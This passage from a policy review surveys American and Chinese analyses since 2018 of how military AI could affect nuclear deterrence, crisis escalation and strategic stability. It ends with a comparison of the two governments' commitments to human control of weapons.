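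- "Subversionists" stressed how easily an adversary can fool AI. This would be reassuring if it helped a country hide its missiles, but dangerous if a country thought it could blind a rival's warning system and attack safely.

RAND's own modelling gave some support to both the Complacents and the Alarmists. Because a mobile launcher keeps moving, destroying one with submarine-launched missiles after a ten-minute flight would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. Accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by would need only one or two warheads. Rivals could therefore agree to keep such weapons a certain distance from each other's launchers, a form of arms control that would not require anyone to inspect software. As early as the late 1980s, an American research project had tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles.

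The workshops also considered an AI that would advise leaders in a crisis but not be connected to the launchers. Geist and Lohn thought AI might play parts of military wargames better than people by 2040. Commanders would then probably trust its suggestions as much as a human adviser's, perhaps without good reason. An adversary could tamper with the adviser's training data, or move its own forces in a pattern designed to mislead it. One very optimistic idea was to share the adviser with the rival, so that each side would know how the other was likely to read events. But the rival could then provoke up to the threshold for escalation.

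Geist and Lohn called for rigorous testing, including attempts to fool the software, and for early discussions among the nuclear powers. Most participants doubted that states could control AI itself, although some of the AI researchers thought control might be possible because so few factories make advanced processors. The group expected the greatest danger just after a new capability appeared, before anyone understood its limits. These were opinions rather than findings, and Geist and Lohn acknowledged that the participants were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues.

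### Proposals for talks and competition, 2021–2024

By 2021 American analysts were putting more effort into remedies. That January, CNAS published a study by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre on confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notifications or hotlines, that make rivals less likely to misread each other (CNAS, 2021). They argued that even safe and reliable AI could speed up combat until people lost control of it. Chinese scholars called this the "singularity", and some Americans called a similar idea "hyperwar".

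Horowitz and Scharre suggested an agreement for autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet warships and aircraft operating close together. They also suggested a commitment to strict human control over nuclear launches. Rules on behaviour suit AI because each side can observe how the other's drones act without seeing their code. But such rules work only if both sides want to avoid a clash, and a government that uses dangerous manoeuvres to apply pressure has less reason to give them up.

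In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in its final report that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. The commissioners wanted the American armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they did not expect Russia or China to respect one. But they urged Washington to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Moscow and Beijing. They also wanted American officials to discuss AI and crisis stability with both governments, though a suitable forum existed only with Russia.

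The State Department's arms control bureau then commissioned a study of AI's nuclear uses, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*. In it, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) wrote that the United States, Russia and China would probably all explore such uses as each looked for an advantage.

In July 2023 CNAS returned to the rivalry with China in *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI*. Jacob Stokes and his co-authors described five ways in which military AI could increase the risk of war. Four involved decision-making, uncrewed systems, surveillance and command networks. The other was that many separate improvements might together give China a military edge. Their nine recommendations included constraining China's military AI, building up America's, and making the subject a "fundamental pillar" of nuclear diplomacy with Beijing. They cited ChatGPT to show how suddenly a technology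 can mature, but noted that the major advances so far had been largely civilian.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, Stokes (2024) said he thought a shift in the overall military balance was perhaps the most likely source of danger. Much of that shift might come from routine software for maintenance, supply and training, which would let the PLA get more military power from the same spending. If the combined improvements tipped the balance towards Beijing, the risk of conflict could rise. Stokes also warned that AI could leave leaders less time to decide, give them bad information and put pressure on both countries to use weapons before losing them.

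Stokes acknowledged that there was little public evidence of AI systems in service with the PLA, and that none of its lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. He expected China to use AI to disrupt enemy command networks and later to direct weapons and plan battles. He thought it would hesitate to use AI for strategic decisions because its leaders insist on tight political control of nuclear weapons.

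He recommended "bold action" to slow China's military AI, but action narrow enough not to harm the United States. He also supported talks, with modest expectations. The two governments could start by ranking military uses of AI by risk, sharing selected information about testing, and discussing how to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions.

### Three nuclear rivals, 2025–2026

Stokes's next major study, CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), again covered Russia. He wrote it with Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy from 2021 to 2023, and two specialists on Russia and Europe, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker. They argued that China's build-up had turned a nuclear order led by Washington and Moscow into a more volatile one with three main powers.

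Three rivals are harder to balance than two. Suppose each has 1,500 warheads, and one builds up to 3,000 to match the other two combined. Each of the others would then need 4,500 to do the same. AI adds to the problem because a country cannot easily aim a new capability at one rival alone. Geist and Lohn had already observed that Russia and China feared that American technology for tracking smaller nuclear powers' mobile missiles might one day threaten their own.

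Besides autonomy, the CNAS paper considered three other types of military AI: software that classifies data, software that analyses and predicts, and generative AI, which includes the language models behind chatbots. It grouped the nuclear dangers under command and control, the balance between nuclear forces, and entanglement with conventional systems that use AI.

They considered some uses within these groups more dangerous than others, depending on what role people played, whether the AI became a single point of failure, and whether it helped attackers more than defenders. By these criteria, a program that interpreted both radar and satellite warnings would be riskier than one that handled only radar. A tool that finds weaknesses in computer networks could be stabilising if defenders fix those weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them.

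Washington could carry out most of the report's eight recommendations alone. For example, it could include AI in its reviews of the American arsenal, or invest in AI that protects satellites and networks to make attacking them less tempting. The report also called for criteria for how and when to keep people involved in "all nuclear-related processes". The National Security Commission had been concerned with who authorises a launch, but these criteria would also cover the systems that inform the decision. CNAS's *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), a press summary, urged policymakers to act before the technologies came into wide use. The report itself is a synthesis for foreign-policy generalists, so it is more useful for sorting the risks than for showing how likely they are.

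Other recent work pays more attention to private companies and to AI's possible benefits. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), writing for the Washington-based Nuclear Threat Initiative, examined how commercial innovation affects nuclear security. They identified new threats to nuclear forces, new pathways to nuclear use and a greater risk of proliferation and nuclear terrorism. But they listed as many opportunities, including more confident warning of attack, more resilient deterrence and better tools for arms control.

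In 2024 Scharre and Michael Depp had likewise argued that bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command offered opportunities and risks. Two years later, the defence website War on the Rocks asked them to revisit the argument. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) said that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as using AI to protect nuclear command networks against hackers. But the Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had recently used AI to support analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Scharre and Depp also welcomed China's public agreement with the United States, in November 2024, that humans must control nuclear weapons. They had called for such a step in their original article, but considered it only a beginning.

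This account is reassuring about nuclear launches but less so about the early stages of a crisis. AI has quickly entered the intelligence and planning work where, as Kania had warned, a hidden error could mislead the person in charge. Geist and Lohn thought a capable AI adviser on escalation was a reasonable prospect for 2040. By mid-2026 American forces had already used AI to help plan real operations, though Scharre and Depp mention no use of it to advise on nuclear escalation.

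Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs institute, launched a project on AI and nuclear risk in the second half of 2026, after several setbacks for arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February without a successor. In May a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had ended without agreement, and in July China had tested a missile in the Pacific for only the third time. Washington was expanding its missile defences, and in August the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, had called for "rationally employable, limited options" to manage nuclear escalation. The project's contributors doubt that the Cold War model of arms control can work for three nuclear "peers".

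They see AI as a possible way forward because concern about it has already produced some international cooperation. Governments that refuse to negotiate over warheads might still agree on how to use AI around them. The analysts plan to look for measures that Beijing would accept and that different political leaders in Washington could support. Earlier CNAS reports also recommended talks with China but concentrated on what American policymakers should do.

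The obvious objections are that AI changes quickly, governments want to keep their options open while a technology is young, and private companies develop much of it, so an agreement could soon be out of date. The paper argues that the pace of military adoption matters more than the pace of invention, because armed forces need years to change their training, doctrine and routines before they can use AI well. Commercial involvement may even help, because an agreement can refer to public testing standards more easily than to classified programmes. The argument about slow adoption is more persuasive for new weapons than for analysis software, which a headquarters may be able to start using without buying new ships or aircraft.

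The project also shifts attention away from algorithms that launch nuclear weapons by themselves. Governments have found these easy to disavow but have not formally committed to renouncing them. The authors think the consequences of military AI depend more on the organisations that use it than on what any single model can do.

### The dispute over restraint and speed

American analysts broadly agree that the United States should develop military AI and make it safe. They disagree about whether it is more dangerous to field a promising system that still needs testing or to let China get ahead.

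The argument for speed is about deterrence. To illustrate Stokes's warning about the military balance with invented numbers, suppose a Chinese leader values a successful invasion of Taiwan at 100 and a failed one at −150. Invading is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. If better targeting, planning and supply raised that chance from 50% to 65%, deterrence would fail even if nobody misread a signal and no machine malfunctioned. American restraint would help only if China also held back, and Stokes notes that Beijing reveals little about its military AI. The National Security Commission doubted a ban on autonomous weapons because of a similar distrust.

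Advocates of restraint reply that an American lead could also cause a war. Surveillance software that helps defend Taiwan might also help find China's nuclear missiles. The more leaders expect to lose by being struck first, the less suspicion they need before attacking seems worthwhile. Geist and Lohn expected the weaker side in an intelligence race to consider itself unacceptably vulnerable and become more suspicious. An American lead in AI might therefore deter a Chinese leader who was confident of winning but alarm one who feared a disarming attack.

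American analysts also doubt that keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons is enough. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Daryl Kimball warns of a more dangerous era unless governments agree on new restraints. His Arms Control Association is a partner in the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project, which is developing measures to prevent accidents. American policy requires human action to carry out a president's decision, which the project's organisers consider necessary but insufficient. A president could still give the order in response to a false warning from an AI system.

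Those who favour adopting military AI quickly can answer that delay also carries safety risks. AI could catch false alarms and protect command networks, and a military that waits would go longer without those benefits. It would also have less time to learn when to trust the software.

The two sides are closer on particular systems than these general arguments suggest. There is little reason to hold back maintenance software, because an error in it is unlikely to start a war. None of the American works described here urges the Pentagon to rush AI into nuclear warning. The two sides disagree mainly about surveillance, targeting and planning tools, which could do most to strengthen conventional deterrence but could also mislead commanders or threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. The case for speed is weakest for systems that would help find Chinese missiles, because the better such a system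 works, the more reason Beijing has to fear a first strike.

Institutions on both sides of the debate have donors with an interest in the outcome. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, paid for a workshop and report on AI and nuclear weapons by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026). CNAS's donors include defence companies that could gain from faster military adoption of AI.

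Some analysts question the warnings. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders will not hand nuclear decisions to software. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to give up such power. In China, only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, has the authority to launch. This is a good argument against the fear of an automated launch, and it fits Scharre and Depp's account of the Pentagon's priorities. It does not answer the concern about decision support, since a leader who would never let software decide might still rely on its output.

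CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues more broadly that researchers had yet to explore the claims about AI's destabilising effects beyond the existing literature. This criticism applies to much of the American work. Kania relied on Chinese documents, Geist and Lohn mainly on expert opinion and a model of missile hunting, and *Averting AI Armageddon* on earlier research. None of them observed how commanders behave when an AI system advises them in a crisis.

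## What have Chinese analysts warned, and how has their message changed?

In August 2018, the year of Geist and Lohn's RAND study, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of CISS, a think tank at Tsinghua University, published a detailed warning about AI and nuclear war. They feared that AI would help the United States find China's nuclear missiles. Chinese analysts still fear this, but they now also warn of dangers such as hacked warning systems, commanders who trust software too much, and crises that move too fast for leaders to control. They have also become more specific about American programmes and more interested in rules that both countries might accept. Some have argued throughout that AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact or even makes it safer.

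### Chen and Zhu on credible retaliation, 2018

Tsinghua CISS's report *Uncertainties* begins by noting that scientists consider today's AI "weak", meaning that each program can do only one kind of task. Chen and Zhu's argument did not require more advanced AI, because software that was good at spotting missile launchers would be enough.

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) gives a full account of Chen and Zhu's argument that AI could upset the balance between major powers just by making retaliation less credible, even if it did not destroy a country's second-strike forces. They wrote that AI's ability to search for targets had already made China and Russia more worried about American efforts to track mobile launchers. They argued that stealthy drones that could get past defences would make this worse by giving an attacker a less risky and more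 effective option.

Leaders who doubted that their missiles would survive would feel more pressure to strike first. They could instead build more dangerous weapons to make up for the lost deterrence. Their rival would probably respond, and the resulting arms race could push both countries into deploying unsafe AI systems.

Chen and Zhu also considered how the threatened country could protect itself. It could attack its rival's sensors, or use deception or "adversarial networks", a machine-learning technique that can produce false images to fool recognition software. These measures would make its missiles harder to find, but they would also deepen the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to feel safer make another feel less safe. The rival would find the situation harder to interpret and might misjudge it.

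An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 5% chance that China is about to attack. It also believes that China would jam American satellites before 90% of attacks, but in only 2% of crises in which it planned no attack. If China now jams the satellites just to hide its launchers, Washington should raise its estimate to about 70%, which is above the 60% at which the leader in the earlier example would strike first. If Washington had expected jamming in 30% of crises with no planned attack, its estimate would rise to only about 14%. Protective measures are therefore most alarming when the rival has not seen them before or does not expect them.

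Chen and Zhu concluded that countries could face a choice between attacking too early and losing the war. This resembles Schelling's story of the householder and the burglar, except that Schelling's two men are equally well armed. In Chen and Zhu's version, one side sees much better than the other, and the side that sees less has the most reason to panic. The argument is strongest if a government needs to be nearly certain that it could retaliate, and weaker if Chinese leaders have been satisfied with much less certainty, as Wu inferred from China's past behaviour.

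### Drone swarms and hacked warnings, 2019–2021

In 2019 Luo Xi, of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, warned in the title of a two-page article that AI might increase the risk of nuclear war. The article appeared in *World Affairs*, a Chinese magazine for general readers. Yuan's survey *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), which spells the name Luo Yi, cites the article for the claims that AI could help an enemy locate nuclear weapons, leave leaders less time to decide, and invite attacks on command and control systems.

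By then, some Chinese authors were comparing AI to nuclear weapons. In *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University noted that people had called AI and unmanned vehicles the "second nuclear weapon", and added that a new cold war, driven by AI, had perhaps already begun. The essay appeared in a SIPRI collection of East Asian views, Saalman (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*.

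In *Intelligent Weapons*, Huang Zhong (2020), of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, argued that countries with the best military AI would be more willing to use or threaten to use strategic nuclear weapons to gain an overall advantage. A country losing a war fought with AI might use smaller, tactical nuclear weapons to regain the initiative in one area. This second danger came from losing the conventional war and could arise even if every missile was safe, whereas the danger Chen and Zhu described came from doubts about surviving a first strike.

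On 20 July 2021 the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, published an article by Xu Lin and two co-authors that called AI a key variable for global strategic stability. Alex Richter describes the article in a June 2025 review for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Xu and his co-authors warned that drone swarms could get through several layers of air defence and strike first at missile launchers, command networks and early-warning systems. The attacker could then achieve "unilaterally assured destruction". The term is a play on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

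They also warned that enemies could mislead software by choosing what to show it. If a program treated launchers leaving their bases as the clearest sign of a coming attack, an enemy who knew this could keep its launchers at home and attack with submarines, or send out empty trucks to cause a false alarm.

A few months later, authors at the National University of Defense Technology argued that an AI-assisted cyberattack could paralyse nuclear weapon systems so quickly that leaders would come under more pressure to use them. The victim would have little time to detect the attack and work out who was responsible, especially if it planned to launch on warning. Fake video or audio of senior leaders, planted where a rival's intelligence services would find it, could also cause a misjudgement.

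For a 2020 CSET study of the early Chinese literature, Ryan Fedasiuk read 58 journal articles published from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence-industry engineers and academics at leading universities. He used a common framework to record each article's claims about AI's effects on military capabilities and strategic stability. He chose journal articles because official plans are a poor guide to how AI development goes, and public statements from Beijing may be "cheap talk".

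Fedasiuk found that these experts expected AI to undermine strategic stability, both in general and in China's relations with Washington. Their most common arguments were that it could lead governments to misjudge each other or escalate a conflict, and that it could make retaliation harder. They worried most about non-nuclear American systems, including the AGM-158C anti-ship missile, tools that automatically find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, and software for training and decision support. They feared that such systems could overwhelm Chinese air defences, expose command networks or leave China less time to respond.

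The same experts were enthusiastic about what AI could do for China. They expected it to help China track and strike enemy forces, and to lower the cost of deploying forces or using them to send signals. But they worried that an enemy could fool or hack AI systems. Chinese engineers were short of data, computing power and technically trained personnel.

Fedasiuk also concluded that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. He compared this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. He checked the Chinese estimates against public reporting, which would miss secret American programmes, so some may have been more accurate than they looked. Even mistaken estimates can have real effects, because Chinese experts often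 cited the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up their own research.

### Analysts who think AI could help

Chen and Zhu had themselves given some reasons for optimism. Nuclear powers that distrust each other have to guess at each other's intentions, and better reconnaissance could give their leaders more credible information. AI could also help inspectors check nuclear facilities under a disarmament agreement. Chen and Zhu wrote that the instability AI causes was "not completely unsolvable" at a technical level. For example, a country could strengthen its missile silos so that enough survived a first strike.

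Better reconnaissance could make a crisis either safer or more dangerous. Satellite images showing that China's warheads were still in storage might calm Washington, but images that detailed might also show American planners where to aim. Both countries would be safer only if the images showed what forces were doing without showing exactly where each launcher was, or if the launchers could move before an attack arrived.

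Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University, which trains diplomats, and Wang Dong of Peking University made a broader case in *The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance* (2020). They described current AI as a tool for processing data according to clear rules, and examined its effects on three levels. Individual weapons would become more capable, and unmanned ones cheaper. Forces would form looser networks without a single centre, making them more flexible and more likely to survive an attack. The cycle of observing, deciding and acting would speed up.

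Jia and Wang concluded that these changes would strengthen the conventional deterrence of major powers and leave nuclear deterrence untouched, so AI would help to preserve a fragile balance between those powers. Their argument is partly persuasive, because a force with no single centre is harder to cripple with a surprise attack, which gives each side less to gain by attacking first. It is weaker on faster decisions, which Jia and Wang treated as an advantage in battle but others feared would leave leaders no time to stop a war.

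Another article in the same journal that year, which Richter summarises, questioned whether AI could threaten nuclear forces at all. It argued that drones with conventional warheads are ineffective against hardened silos and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. Mobile launchers can hide in mountain caves, and no country could deploy enough underwater drones to search the oceans for submarines. Fetter and Sankaran's calculations support the point about submarines. But an attacker could weaken China's deterrent without breaking open silos. Xu and his co-authors had also listed command networks and early-warning systems as targets, and radars and antennas are much easier to damage than silos.

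China also has particular reasons to worry about its submarines. A writer at the University of International Relations in Beijing noted that China has fewer missile submarines than other nuclear powers and that they perform less well. Other Chinese analysts saw an opportunity in cheap underwater drones, which could watch the narrow waters that missile submarines pass through, then follow the submarines or keep them out of certain areas. If such drones worked against American submarines, Washington would have the same fear that Chen and Zhu attributed to Beijing.

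Chinese analysts have also made a practical case for AI in early warning. A 2021 article in the Chinese *Journal of Intelligence* argued that commanders could be overwhelmed by data during a crisis, and that software could sort it quickly, separate false warnings from real ones and so give leaders more time. According to Saalman, Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI would make early warning more reliable. He also expected it to strengthen arms-control agreements by making reviews of nuclear arsenals more efficient. He thought it could improve command systems and autonomous vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons, though many other analysts would consider autonomous nuclear weapons dangerous.

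### Doubts about controlling a crisis, 2022–2024

Zhang Dongdong saw risks as well as benefits. Yuan cites the same article for the argument that AI is a "black box", so neither side can tell how the other's systems reach decisions or what they may do next. This would add to the uncertainty in a crisis. Even a government with excellent warning software could be dangerously unsure about its rival's systems.

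*Global Review*, the journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, published the article in the same 2022 issue as one by Long Kun and Xu Nengwu of the National University of Defense Technology. Long and Xu discussed the international security risks of military AI and ways to govern it. Long had co-written a 2020 article on how combining AI with cyber operations would affect nuclear safety, and Xu had studied American deterrence in space. Saalman includes their work in a body of Chinese research that follows American advances closely and raises many concerns, including arms races, escalation and weaker deterrence.

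Zhu Rongsheng was also moving from describing the danger to asking what to do about it. In *The Challenges of AI Militarisation and a Joint China–US Response* (2021), he noted that the Pentagon's spending on AI had risen from about $600 million in 2016 to $927 million in 2020. He expected the next stage of global governance to deal with AI's effects on international stability. In *The International Security Challenges of AI and Their Governance* (2023), he, Chen Qi and two colleagues identified three competing proposals: borrowing lessons from arms control, banning lethal autonomous weapons, and setting norms for how the technology develops. They did not expect any of these to prevail soon, because too many different actors were influencing the rules.

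By 2024, many Chinese defence experts doubted that governments could keep control of a crisis involving AI. For *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare. Most of the authors worked for the PLA or China's defence industry. Almost every article that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control.

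Chinese analysts gave many of the same reasons as American analysts, such as the speed of operations, unpredictable software and rushed testing. Experts at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale military use of AI would "further increase the uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". PLA Air Force authors agreed, and others warned that autonomous systems could push opponents towards "infinite escalation".

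These doubts matter because the PLA's doctrine of war control assumes that escalation is easier to control, and treats a crisis as a chance to gain an advantage. Bresnick cites official PLA guidance from 2013 that described measured escalation as a useful political tool, though Chinese theorists have been less confident about controlling nuclear escalation. If the newer articles are right, a Chinese leader who gradually raised the pressure on Taiwan could lose control at an early step. Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach, and he did not consider the articles authoritative PLA guidance.

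The near-unanimity in Bresnick's review is weaker evidence than it sounds. Bresnick does not say how many of the 50 papers discussed escalation, and an author who saw no danger would have had less reason to mention it. The authors also read many of the same foreign works, so their agreement does not amount to 50 independent judgements. In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, an annotated bibliography, Su and Yuan (2023) introduce one passage by two PLA analysts as following a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson. Bresnick's review does still show that many people inside China's defence establishment are willing to publish warnings about escalation.

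The two American reviews suggest a change of emphasis. Much of the fear in Fedasiuk's sample concerned particular American systems that might defeat Chinese defences, while the analysts in Bresnick's worried more about AI itself, including China's own. Some of this difference may arise because Fedasiuk examined military capabilities as well as stability, whereas Bresnick concentrated on escalation.

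### The focus on American systems, 2025

The most detailed recent Chinese study again focuses on the United States. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (Ding and Jiang, 2025) argues that Washington is allowing AI to spread from conventional to nuclear weapons in order to keep its military superiority. Ding Yi is at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang Tianjiao is at Fudan University's development institute. Shanghai's social-science planning programme supported the research.

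Ding and Jiang define crisis stability much as American strategists do, and they describe two ways in which American AI could reduce it.

The first warning is about the balance between attack and defence. Better American weapons, tracking and missile defence would reinforce one another, so Washington might have more reason to strike first.

The second way starts with American commanders who keep the final decision but depend on AI to make it. War is getting faster, so they may have to hand over part of their judgement. Ding and Jiang cite a team at Carnegie Mellon University that cut the time for a decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They also cite research on the causes of automation bias, which found that people resent betrayal by a machine less than betrayal by another person, and assume that the safety checks on an old system still apply to the new one. Their example from war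 is Israel's Lavender system, which suggested targets in Gaza. Its operators said they did little more than approve its choices.

A system that commanders trusted this much could fail because of scarce training data, false radar signals or confusion over attacks on bases with both conventional and nuclear weapons. It could also reflect its developers' prejudices. Ding and Jiang think American developers might build in the assumption that relations with China are hostile, which would make the software more likely to recommend an attack. This idea is unusual in the Chinese works described here. Researchers could test it by giving the same crisis to systems trained on different material.

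Their evidence about American weapons is uneven. They cite a 2018 news report on a secret Pentagon project to find hidden nuclear missiles with AI, and a former head of US Strategic Command who expected AI to play an important part in the next nuclear command system. Both are directly relevant. But they also cite an upgrade to the data storage of an older command network and new components for nuclear warheads, neither of which needs AI. They describe a test in which an unmanned tanker refuelled an F/A-18F fighter as a boost to an aircraft that might carry nuclear weapons, although American aircraft carriers have not carried such weapons since the early 1990s. These examples fit Fedasiuk's finding that Chinese experts tend to overestimate American military AI.

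Ding and Jiang also expect an arms race. They present China's newer missiles, such as the mobile DF-41, as a response to American threats. An arms race would be hard to stop because private companies lead much of the development, and because inspectors cannot count algorithms as they can count silos. The purpose of the software may also be unclear, because an AI system that tracks incoming missiles is useful for defence but could support a policy of launch on warning.

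Ding and Jiang argue that China should respond by improving its own military AI. They claim that better Chinese warning and command systems would give leaders longer to decide and reduce errors, making crises more stable. Yet they consider American improvements in missile warning and defence a threat. This difference makes some sense, because a country with fewer missiles has more reason to fear a first strike, so a system that makes it feel safer could calm both sides. But American leaders would also benefit from more time and fewer false alarms. Better Chinese sensors could also make it more practical for China to launch on warning, a policy that Ding and Jiang themselves consider dangerous.

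They do not want China to rely on strength alone. They suggest that both countries commit to human control of nuclear weapons, test AI systems strictly, improve their hotlines and give advance notice of sensitive military activities. China could also encourage all nuclear powers to give up launch on warning. Another proposal is for the two countries to agree not to try to fool or disrupt each other's nuclear AI. That would remove a serious danger, but it would be hard to enforce because software is so difficult to inspect, as Ding and Jiang explain.

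In February that year, Zhu Qichao, of the National University of Defense Technology, wrote for a wider audience in the magazine *People's Tribune* about how AI is becoming a weapon and how to govern it. Saalman cites this article and Zhang Dongdong's for a list of dangers that includes nuclear misuse, the spread of weapons and unclear responsibility for mistakes. But Zhu Qichao also writes about the need to move quickly. In October, in *AI Empowerment of National Security*, Zhu quoted Xi Jinping's call to "face the gaps squarely" and "redouble our efforts" on AI.

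In April Zhang Gaosheng, of the Foreign Ministry's think tank, the China Institute of International Studies, warned on a Chinese news site that AI in nuclear command systems would make misjudgement more likely. Lu Chuanying, a former head of a research centre on governing cyberspace, argued that if nobody outside a nuclear command system knows how its AI works, people may doubt its decisions in an emergency. In the journal *Contemporary International Relations*, Yang Nan, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, examined the state of American military AI and its strategic effects. Yuan treats Yang's article as an example of how closely Chinese experts watch other nuclear powers.

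### What had changed by 2026

In a survey that the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network published in May 2026, Yuan finds that Chinese experts have little trust in AI and want people to stay central to nuclear decisions. They fear errors that nobody can explain, and escalation based on data that an enemy has corrupted. But they see no clear sign that any nuclear power intends to give AI control of its weapons. Yuan also reports "general confidence" that strategic stability can hold, because military uses of AI are still limited and nuclear powers work hard to protect, hide and duplicate their forces.

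That is a calmer view than Chen and Zhu's in 2018, but their main concern remains. Yuan still lists AI's effect on the balance between attack and defence among its most destabilising effects. He cites Chen and Zhu's report and a 2020 article for this, so his survey is better evidence that the idea still circulates than of how strongly people hold it today.

Decision support has become more prominent in Chinese warnings. The 2021 *PLA Daily* article stressed drone swarms, which play no part in Ding and Jiang's two routes to nuclear war. Interest in using AI has grown along with concern about it, and Yuan cites a 2026 article in a Chinese military magazine that calls generative AI an important source of information for commanders. Chinese authors are also writing more about law and ethics, including the danger that software will pick the wrong targets and kill civilians. But Yuan finds few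 specific Chinese views on how AI affects the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces.

In *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap* (2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue that the comparison with nuclear weapons, which Cai repeated in 2019, leads to two mistakes. The first is to assume that AI works like nuclear technology, and can be controlled in the same way, because both are disruptive. The second is to treat competition between China and the United States as a repeat of the Cold War, which leaves out every other country involved. Their criticism is useful for anyone designing an agreement, since inspectors cannot track software as they track uranium. It does less to answer Chen and Zhu, whose concern about AI's effects on existing nuclear forces does not depend on the two technologies being alike.

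In *Beyond Dualism*, Qi Haotian (2025), of Peking University, argues that countries can come into conflict because they judge the same risk differently. Qi classifies uses of AI by how dangerous they are and how easily people can recognise the danger. If one government considers a system risky and another does not, they will differ in how much they want to cooperate and how carefully they protect themselves, which makes friction more likely. For instance, if Beijing believed that an AI planning tool was bringing war closer while Washington regarded it as office software, American officials might see no need to discuss it.

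Warnings about military AI now come as older agreements are breaking down. In *What is nuclear order?*, published in August 2026, Jiang wrote that the Cold War nuclear order had ended for good and that nothing had yet replaced it.

The American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026 could have tested some of these ideas, but Yuan does not link the war to Chinese debates about escalation. He notes that the attackers killed much of Iran's top leadership within hours, and he presents the war as proof of how deeply AI has entered military operations. He relies on American and British accounts, and uses them to show the advantage that AI gives an attacker. The speed of the strikes is still relevant to China, where a small group of leaders would have to survive long enough to order retaliation.

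## What do the two governments say, and do they mean the same by human control?

Beijing mentions miscalculation and strategic stability more often than Washington does when writing about military AI, usually in general terms and often to criticise the United States. Washington says less about escalation but has published a more precise rule for nuclear launches. Both promise human control, the principle that people, not machines, make a given military decision, but they apply it to different weapons. Their wording matters because governments, unlike the analysts described so far, can make commitments on behalf of their armed forces.

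| Document | Escalation or stability as a risk of military AI | Wording on the role of people |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | | |
| Position paper, December 2021 | Yes: miscalculation, escalation, strategic balance | Human control of "relevant weapon systems" |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | No, but urges prudence in military AI | Human control of AI in general |
| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | Yes: strategic stability | Human control of "all relevant weapons systems" |
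| Defence Ministry statement, March 2026 | No: fears losing control of the technology | "Human primacy"; the English version adds relevant weapon systems |
| Shen Jian in Geneva, June 2026 | Not in the published summary | Human control of relevant weapon systems "at all times" |
| Chen Yixin's article, September 2026 | Not in its passage on war | None in that passage |
| **United States** | | |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Discusses both at length, but as nuclear issues | A human "in the loop" for nuclear use |
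| Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, January 2023 | No: fears unintended attacks | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | No: fears accidents and unintended behaviour | A responsible human chain of command |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No | No general rule for weapons |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | No: fears moving too slowly | No general rule for weapons |

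### Beijing's warnings

In *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) asked countries, "especially major countries", to avoid deepening strategic miscalculation, escalating conflicts or damaging the global strategic balance. It also asked them not to seek "absolute military advantage", and not to use technology prematurely if the consequences could be serious. Analysts in both countries describe similar dangers. But the ministry did not explain how AI might cause a miscalculation, and the paper never mentions nuclear weapons.

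Human control comes up in a different part of the paper, on the technology's security and reliability, where the ministry wrote that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. This addresses malfunctions but would do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, since a commander in full control of a missile could still unknowingly aim it at a radar that serves nuclear forces.

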